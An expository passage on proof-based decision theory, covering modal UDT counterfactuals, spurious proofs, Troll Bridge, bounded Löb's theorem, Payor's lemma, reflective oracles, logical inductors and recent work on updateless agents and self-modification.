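Simply running the search on another agent doesn't work. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns Low, in an environment where High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it proves "if the program returns Med, it gets 3". The search may therefore recommend Med. They wonder whether such a program is an agent or more like a rock with "Low" written on it.

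Fallenstein's definition adds a check. Action i *leads to* outcome j if PA proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ and does not prove ¬Aᵢ. In terms of models, there is at least one model in which the agent takes action i, and outcome j occurs in all such models. The definition can fail to give an answer for two reasons:

- There are *not enough counterfactuals* if PA proves ¬Aᵢ, so that no model has the agent taking action i. This is the case for High and Med when the program always returns Low.
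- The counterfactuals are *ambiguous* if action i has different outcomes in different models. An example is the problem in which the best action depends on PA's consistency. With action 1 listed first, modal UDT in PA takes it both at world 0, where it gets the second-best outcome, and at world 2, where it gets the best.

An agent and its universe are *fully informative* if every action leads to some outcome. In that case, modal UDT takes an action that leads to j, the best outcome that any action leads to. Its search for a better outcome fails, because any action it found would lead to that outcome, and no action leads to anything better than j. Its search for j then succeeds.

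This condition excludes some cases in which modal UDT clearly does well. In the simple 5-and-10 problem with the $10 bill listed first, PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $5, so the agent doesn't have enough counterfactuals about the $5 bill. Fallenstein therefore calls a pair *sufficiently informative* if it is fully informative or if PA proves Aᵢ → U₁ for some action i. In the second case, the agent stops searching at the top level and gets the best outcome on the list.

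Fallenstein calls the guarantee rather trivial, and the definition is mainly useful because it can show when not to expect good behaviour. In the problem that depends on PA's consistency, modal UDT in PA takes the wrong action, but the ambiguity is a warning that it might.

The variant with the provability condition has no such warning. Action 2 leads to $5, and action 1 leads to $0 because the agent takes it at world 0 and gets nothing there. The pair is fully informative, so modal UDT counts as optimal when it takes the $5.

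A comment on *Third-person counterfactuals* proposes allowing extra axioms, so that action i leads to outcome j if, for some true closed formula φ, PA+φ proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ and doesn't prove ¬Aᵢ. Fallenstein replied that the consistency axioms ¬□^ℓ⊥ are enough, and suggested an agent that moves on to PA+1 when the counterfactuals in PA are ambiguous. Neither idea helps here. With no extra axiom, action 1 still leads to $0. Adding ¬□⊥ gives PA+1, which proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, so no counterfactuals are left. Fallenstein's agent never moves on to PA+1, because the counterfactuals in PA aren't ambiguous.

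The same difficulty arises for any action an agent doesn't really take. The formula for that action is false in every world from some point up, so the definition's result for it always depends on finitely many low worlds, where PA or one of its extensions is "inconsistent". Stronger axioms remove these worlds from the bottom up, but no axiom adds a world in which the agent acts differently and arithmetic is as it really is.

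### Two standards of success

The optimality theorem is about whether *another agent* would have done better in the same problem. Fallenstein calls this comparison a physical counterfactual, since it replaces one agent with another. A logical counterfactual is instead about whether *this agent* would have done better by acting differently. Any part of the universe that depends on the agent's algorithm has to change along with the action.

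According to *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein, Soares and Easwaran discussed both the physical and the logical version. They chose the physical version because it seemed easier to analyse, and they quickly proved the first form of the theorem. But Fallenstein thinks the logical version is the one people care about.

In the evil problem for a theory T, T fails by the physical standard but not by the logical one. It fails by the physical standard because any agent that acts differently from T gets the best outcome. It does not fail by the logical standard because, if T had acted differently, the action in the problem's description of T would have changed too. The two actions would still match, and T would still get the second-best outcome.

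The proof-based definition gives the same result. When modal UDT in PA faces its own evil problem, the outcome is provably the second-best one, and each of its two actions occurs at some world. Under this definition, both actions therefore lead to the second-best outcome.

The results for modal UDT in PA, with action 1 listed first, are:

| Problem | What it gets | Best result for another agent | What its other action leads to, by proof |
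|---|---|---|---|
| Its own evil problem | second-best | best | second-best |
| Best action depends on PA's consistency | second-best | best | no answer |
| 5-and-10 with provability condition | $5 | $10 | $0 |

Only the last row is a problem for the logical standard. In the evil problem, the proof-based answer is what one would expect if the agent's action were changed. In the 5-and-10 variant, however, one would expect the agent to get $10 if it took action 1, because PA would still prove only true things. I think this counts against using proofs to evaluate counterfactuals, but not against asking what the agent itself could have done.

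Newcomb's problem with a predictor that searches PA gives a similar result when modal UDT in PA+1 lists two-boxing first and gets $1,000. One-boxing then leads to $0 in PA+1, because the only world above world 0 where the agent one-boxes is world 2, and the opaque box is empty there. By this standard the agent has made the best choice, although a program that always one-boxes would do far better.

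### Is the reasoning really wrong?

Sam Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a simpler case. Action 1 pays $10 if PA is consistent and $0 otherwise, and action 2 pays $5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so pays $10, and action 2 if not. PA proves that action 1 pays $0:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and doesn't get $0. Then PA is consistent and action 1 pays $10.
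2. Since the agent took action 1, its proof search succeeded. PA therefore proves that action 1 pays $10.
3. PA can verify that this proof exists, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1.
4. Together, these imply that PA proves that the agent gets $10, and so that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is then inconsistent, which contradicts step 1.

Eisenstat objects to step 2 because it goes from an effect (the action) back to its cause (the successful search). This is valid logic, but people don't usually reason this way about what an action would bring about. In a causal diagram, one can cut the links between an action and its causes before asking what follows from it. Eisenstat points out that nobody has a good equivalent for logical facts.

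Unlike Fallenstein's variant, this problem is provably fair, because no action letter is inside a box. Modal UDT in PA+1 therefore gets the $10, whichever action it lists first. The faulty counterfactual is a problem even where stronger axioms correct the choice.

Abram Demski retells the example as a story in *Troll Bridge*, crediting the results to Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of +10 or stay where it is for 0. If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. The agent proves that crossing would blow up the bridge, so it stays. Demski accepts the decision, because the agent can't prove that the bridge is safe. He objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, as though its choice controlled whether PA is consistent.

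One commenter thought the reasoning was sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that PA is consistent, which is possible only if PA is inconsistent. Demski replied with an analogy to chess, in which a player should work out what a move leads to without assuming that only a madman would play it. Otherwise the player might avoid the move for looking insane, even though their avoiding it is the only reason it looks that way.

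The commenter's argument follows from the agent's code, and for this agent "it crosses" is provably equivalent to "PA is inconsistent". But an agent deciding whether to cross needs to know what would happen if it did, and the proof only establishes the conditions under which its code would make it cross. Demski compares the mistake to one attributed to evidential decision theory. In the "smoking lesion" problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential decision theorist may still refuse to smoke because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Both methods evaluate an action by treating it as an observation and inferring what else is likely or provable.

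Another objection is that the result depends on what the agent does when its proof search fails. Demski answers that it would be worrying if the agent's sensible behavior depended on that detail, and that one can adapt the troll to an agent that does something else when its search fails.

One attempted repair compares the lengths of proofs. Scott Garrabrant conjectured that ψ is a genuine consequence of φ if φ → ψ has a short proof and φ → ¬ψ has only much longer ones, or none. Eisenstat's example refutes this, since PA proves that action 1 pays $0 and has no proof that it doesn't. LaVictoire's *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* suggested adding PA's consistency as a premise to the assumption that the agent takes action 1. These two premises contradict each other, so they imply everything. But "the payoff is $10" follows from them in a few steps, while "the payoff is $0"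 seems to require a proof of Gödel's second theorem. An update to the proposal reports that Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too.

The chicken rule gives the agent models in which it takes each action, but in the troll's case, the models in which it crosses are ones where it does so for a bad reason. Dropping the rule isn't an easy fix either, because the agent would again be open to ordinary spurious proofs, which *Troll Bridge* describes as much more common than this problem.

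## Bounded proofs and probabilistic beliefs

Modal UDT depends on two large idealizations. It can determine whether a statement has a proof of any length, and it acts only on what it can prove, so it cannot use a statement that is merely 90% likely. Researchers have studied dropping each idealization, though mostly outside modal universes.

### Proofs with a length limit

An agent can do without an oracle if it searches only the proofs of up to k characters. There are finitely many of these, so the search always ends. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, introduces a box for this kind of search. In the notation used here, □[k]φ means that φ has a PA proof of at most k characters. (Critch writes k as a subscript, but □_ℓ already stands for provability in PA+ℓ.)

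Löb's three facts about the box still hold, but each now has a cost in characters:

| Without a limit | With a limit |
|---|---|
| If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ | If φ has a proof of at most k characters, then PA proves □[k]φ |
| □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ) | □[a](φ → ψ) → (□[b]φ → □[a+b+c]ψ), for a constant c |
| □φ → □□φ | □[k]φ → □[E(k)]□[k]φ |

E(k) is the number of characters that PA needs to verify a proof of k characters. Critch expects E(k) to grow only in proportion to k in a realistic proof checker.

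The bounded version of Löb's theorem is about a whole family of statements p(k), such as "the agent with limit k one-boxes". Let f(k) be a limit that grows fast enough, meaning faster than E applied to any multiple of log k. If PA proves □[f(k)]p(k) → p(k) for all k, then PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The proof follows Löb's and keeps track of the lengths:

1. Choose a smaller limit g(k) that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). The diagonal lemma supplies a formula ψ(k) that is provably equivalent to □[g(k)]ψ(k) → p(k).
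2. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof within g(k) characters. PA can verify that proof in about E(g(k)) characters. Putting the two together gives a proof of p(k), which is shorter than f(k) once k is large. By assumption, p(k) follows.
3. Step 2 derives p(k) from □[g(k)]ψ(k), which establishes ψ(k) for all large k. PA proves this general statement once, in a fixed number of characters.
4. To get the proof for one particular k, PA only has to add the digits of k, which takes about log k characters. That is less than g(k) for large k, so □[g(k)]ψ(k) is true, and p(k) follows.

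In the single-agent case, suppose a predictor fills the opaque box if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the agent one-boxes. The agent one-boxes if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the box is full. If "the agent one-boxes and the box is full" has a proof somewhat shorter than k characters, both searches succeed and the statement is true. The bounded theorem then implies that the agent one-boxes and the box is full whenever k is large enough.

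Formally, this is the same as two bounded FairBots playing each other. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the bots would do. All of them either expected both searches to end without finding a proof or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

How large k has to be is an open problem. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, asks how long the shortest proof of P can be, given a proof of □P → P with k symbols. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would show how much searching is enough. Step 2 also requires PA itself to prove that the combined length stays below f(k). Levine lists establishing this for a specific proof system as part of the problem.

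*Payor's lemma*, named after James Payor, gives a similar conclusion without using a self-referring sentence. If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x. Since x implies □x → x, PA proves □x → □(□x → x). Together with the assumption, this gives □x → x. PA therefore proves □(□x → x) and, by the assumption again, x.

The lemma suggests an agent that one-boxes exactly when it can prove that if it *provably* one-boxes, the box is full: a₁ ↔ □(□a₁ → the box is full). Against the predictor that searches PA without a limit, "the box is full" is □a₁, so the implication is a tautology. The agent therefore provably one-boxes and gets the million that modal UDT never gets. But in the 5-and-10 problem with the provability condition, the corresponding agent still takes the $5, and no modal decision theory can win in both of LaVictoire and Herreshoff's universes.

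### Which results survive a limit

LaVictoire writes in his lecture notes that Löbian cooperation "and other phenomena" behave the same way with bounded searches, as long as the bounds are large enough. He calls the unbounded setting the easiest one for proving theorems and hopes the results will hold under more realistic limits. Critch goes further and suggests that every theorem of GL may have a bounded counterpart.

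Fallenstein, Easwaran and Soares proved an earlier, bounded version of the optimality theorem in 2014, during Easwaran's two-day visit to MIRI. In the write-up of the unbounded theorem, Fallenstein says the bounded version is more complicated and promises a separate post about it, but doesn't give its exact statement or proof.

A result like this should hold as long as the proof that the best action leads to the best outcome fits within the limit. Any implication that a bounded agent acts on has a valid proof and is therefore true, so the agent never stops its search too early. For Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent, the proof about the best action is short.

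Other fair problems require longer proofs. Suppose action 1 is best if PA has no proof of a contradiction in n characters or fewer, and action 2 is best otherwise. Without the limit on the proof's length, the agent needed PA+1. With the limit, PA can prove the condition for any given n, by checking every string of up to n characters if necessary, so the agent needs a longer search instead of a stronger axiom. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) cites a result of Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák that such a proof takes at least n^ε characters for some ε > 0. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open question whether about n characters are enough.

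A proof that a search fails can be longer than the search allows. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that searches for a proof of at most k characters that it takes action 2. If it finds one, it takes action 1. Otherwise, it takes action 2. The search can't succeed, because the program would then take action 1 and PA would have proved something false. So the program takes action 2. If PA could always prove within k characters what a program does after such a failed search, it would prove that this program takes action 2, and the search would succeed, which is a contradiction.

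To prove that two-boxing pays $1,000, an agent facing a predictor that uses proofs has to prove that the predictor's search fails. This requires a stronger system than the predictor's when proofs are unbounded, and a higher limit than the predictor's when they are bounded. Nobody knows how much higher the limit has to be.

LaVictoire's view is therefore well supported for results that depend on a proof search succeeding, such as Löbian cooperation, but less certain for those that depend on a search failing. Duclaux and colleagues had to leave the results of several matches between programs conditional on the open question about consistency proofs.

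### Predicting the agent and running it

A limit on proof length makes the agent computable but not practical. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of 100 characters, and even simple proofs in PA are much longer than 100 characters. For this reason, Duclaux and colleagues prove what their programs do instead of running the proof searches.

The Kripke table for modal UDT takes only polynomial time to fill in, but it describes an agent with an oracle. A real program that fills in the table and copies the action in the last row always halts, so PA proves what it does, whereas PA often cannot prove what modal UDT does.

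Modal UDT, with one-boxing listed first and set as its default, one-boxes against the predictor that searches PA and gets $0. A program that works this out from the table and then one-boxes does so provably, so the predictor fills its box and the program gets $1,000,000. The table therefore gives the correct payoff for modal UDT but not for the program that copies it.

On fair problems the copy does as well as the original, because the outcome depends only on the action. But someone first has to write the problem as modal formulas. If the agent has only the universe's source code, it must find the right formulas and prove that they match the code, so it needs a proof search again.

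### What ranked outcomes leave out

Ranked outcomes can account for known probabilities, since the levels can stand for expected values. The agent can also randomize. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* defines modal agents that choose actions with probabilities and react to polynomial inequalities between other players' probabilities. The probabilities must be algebraic numbers (roots of polynomials with integer coefficients). PA can decide every such inequality, so the Kripke method still works.

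Uncertainty about mathematical facts is harder to include. Suppose action 1 pays $10 unless the 10^100th decimal digit of π is 7, in which case it pays nothing, and action 2 always pays $1. A sensible gambler would give the digit a 10% chance of being 7, so they would value action 1 at $9 and choose it.

A modal universe can't express this gamble. Its formulas contain only ⊥, connectives and boxes, so the statement about the digit has to be written as ⊤ or ⊥, and whoever writes the list must already know the answer. A bounded agent that reads the universe's source code finds no proof about the digit, but it does find a proof that action 2 pays $1, so it settles for the dollar.

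### Reflective oracles and logical inductors

A *reflective oracle* gives probabilistic answers to questions about programs that use the same oracle. One can ask it whether a program returns 1 with a probability above 50%, for example. If the true probability is exactly 50%, the oracle may answer at random. A program could ask this question about itself and return 1 only if the answer is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong, but if it answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 half the time and there is no contradiction. Demski and Garrabrant describe this randomization as a very general solution to the problem of an agent reasoning about a world that contains the agent.

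*Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, uses the oracle to build an agent that maximizes expected utility. The agent asks the oracle about a program designed so that the answer reveals the better action. It can't estimate an action's value by simulating its environment, because the environment may contain similar agents that simulate it in turn.

This agent follows causal decision theory. It considers what would happen if its own decision component gave a different output while any copy inside a predictor stayed the same, so it would two-box in Newcomb's problem. Reflective oracles let an agent reason about itself, but they don't determine what "if I did X" means. Taylor has also described a version of UDT that uses these oracles.

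Nobody can build a reflective oracle either, though a program can approximate one. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), some reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, which means that a program can keep revising its guesses until they settle on the right answers. This alone doesn't give reflective oracles an advantage over modal UDT, because a provability oracle is limit-computable too. A program can guess "unprovable" until it finds a proof.

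*Logical inductors*, which Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016, deal directly with uncertainty about mathematics. As Levine explains, a logical inductor gives each arithmetical sentence a price on each day, which acts as a probability, while a slow process proves more and more theorems. By definition, no trader that runs in polynomial time and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits against these prices. If the digits of π look random to every such trader, the price of "the nth digit is 7" must approach 10% for large n, which is the estimate the gambler needs.

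An agent can then choose the action with the highest expected payoff, conditional on taking it. The problem of spurious proofs becomes one of division by zero, because the probability of an outcome given an action is undefined if the agent is certain it won't take that action. The usual remedy is to take each action occasionally at random, which serves the same purpose as the chicken rule. Probabilities also don't correct a misleading implication that PA proves. If PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets $0", the prices will eventually reflect this.

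A later commenter on Arbital's *Modal combat*, a page about modal agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, concludes that provability logic is the more restrictive tool. The commenter doubts that modal combat will produce a deeply useful notion of optimality, sees it as a way to illustrate a few basic concepts, and now thinks about decision theory mostly in terms of logical inductors. Another comment, on *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, calls the modal approach "increasingly deprecated" for similar reasons.

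The restriction also makes the modal results precise. A short table shows exactly what modal UDT does, whereas the guarantees for logical inductors mostly concern the long run and don't specify what an agent does on a given day.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

No publication from 2025 or 2026 appears to continue the work on modal universes. The nearest formal work is on games. Duclaux and colleagues designed a Lean formalization of bounded programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and AI agents wrote most of its roughly 159,000 lines. Their paper also cites a 2026 library by A. M. Berns that formalizes the original, unbounded modal agents.

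Newcomb's problem also appears in other frameworks, such as causal models in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) and reinforcement learning in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends reflective oracles to agents that predict a universe containing other agents with the same prediction method.

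The work closest to modal UDT in spirit is by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*. Their updateless agent chooses the policy π with the highest value of

E_p(u | π\* = π),

where u is the agent's utility, p is its probability distribution before any observation, and π\* stands for its own policy. A conditional expectation thus replaces the proof of Aᵢ → Uⱼ.

Demski and colleagues ask whether an agent that reasons probabilistically would ever want to modify itself. Löb's theorem is an obstacle for agents that rely on proofs. PA can't prove that everything it proves is true, so an agent that uses PA can't prove in general that a successor using PA will act only on truths. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that this obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning.

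Their main assumption is a form of fairness, under which two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. Given any policy that includes self-modification, one can write another that behaves the same way from the start without modifying itself. By the assumption, the second policy is just as good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Benson-Tilsen had wondered whether an agent would keep the chicken rule if it could edit its own code. This theorem doesn't settle that question, because it's about agents that maximize expected utility.

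The result is weaker for an agent that chooses one action at a time, as in Dai's first version of UDT. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which one it pressed, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second try. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on one try, red looks better on the other. Demski and colleagues can exclude such cases only by assuming that a policy at least as good overall also looks at least as good at every single step, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". They also assume that the agent doesn't already know its own policy. If it did, the condition "π\* = π" would be a contradiction for every policy but one, and their agent would be in the same position as a proof-based agent that has ruled out an action.
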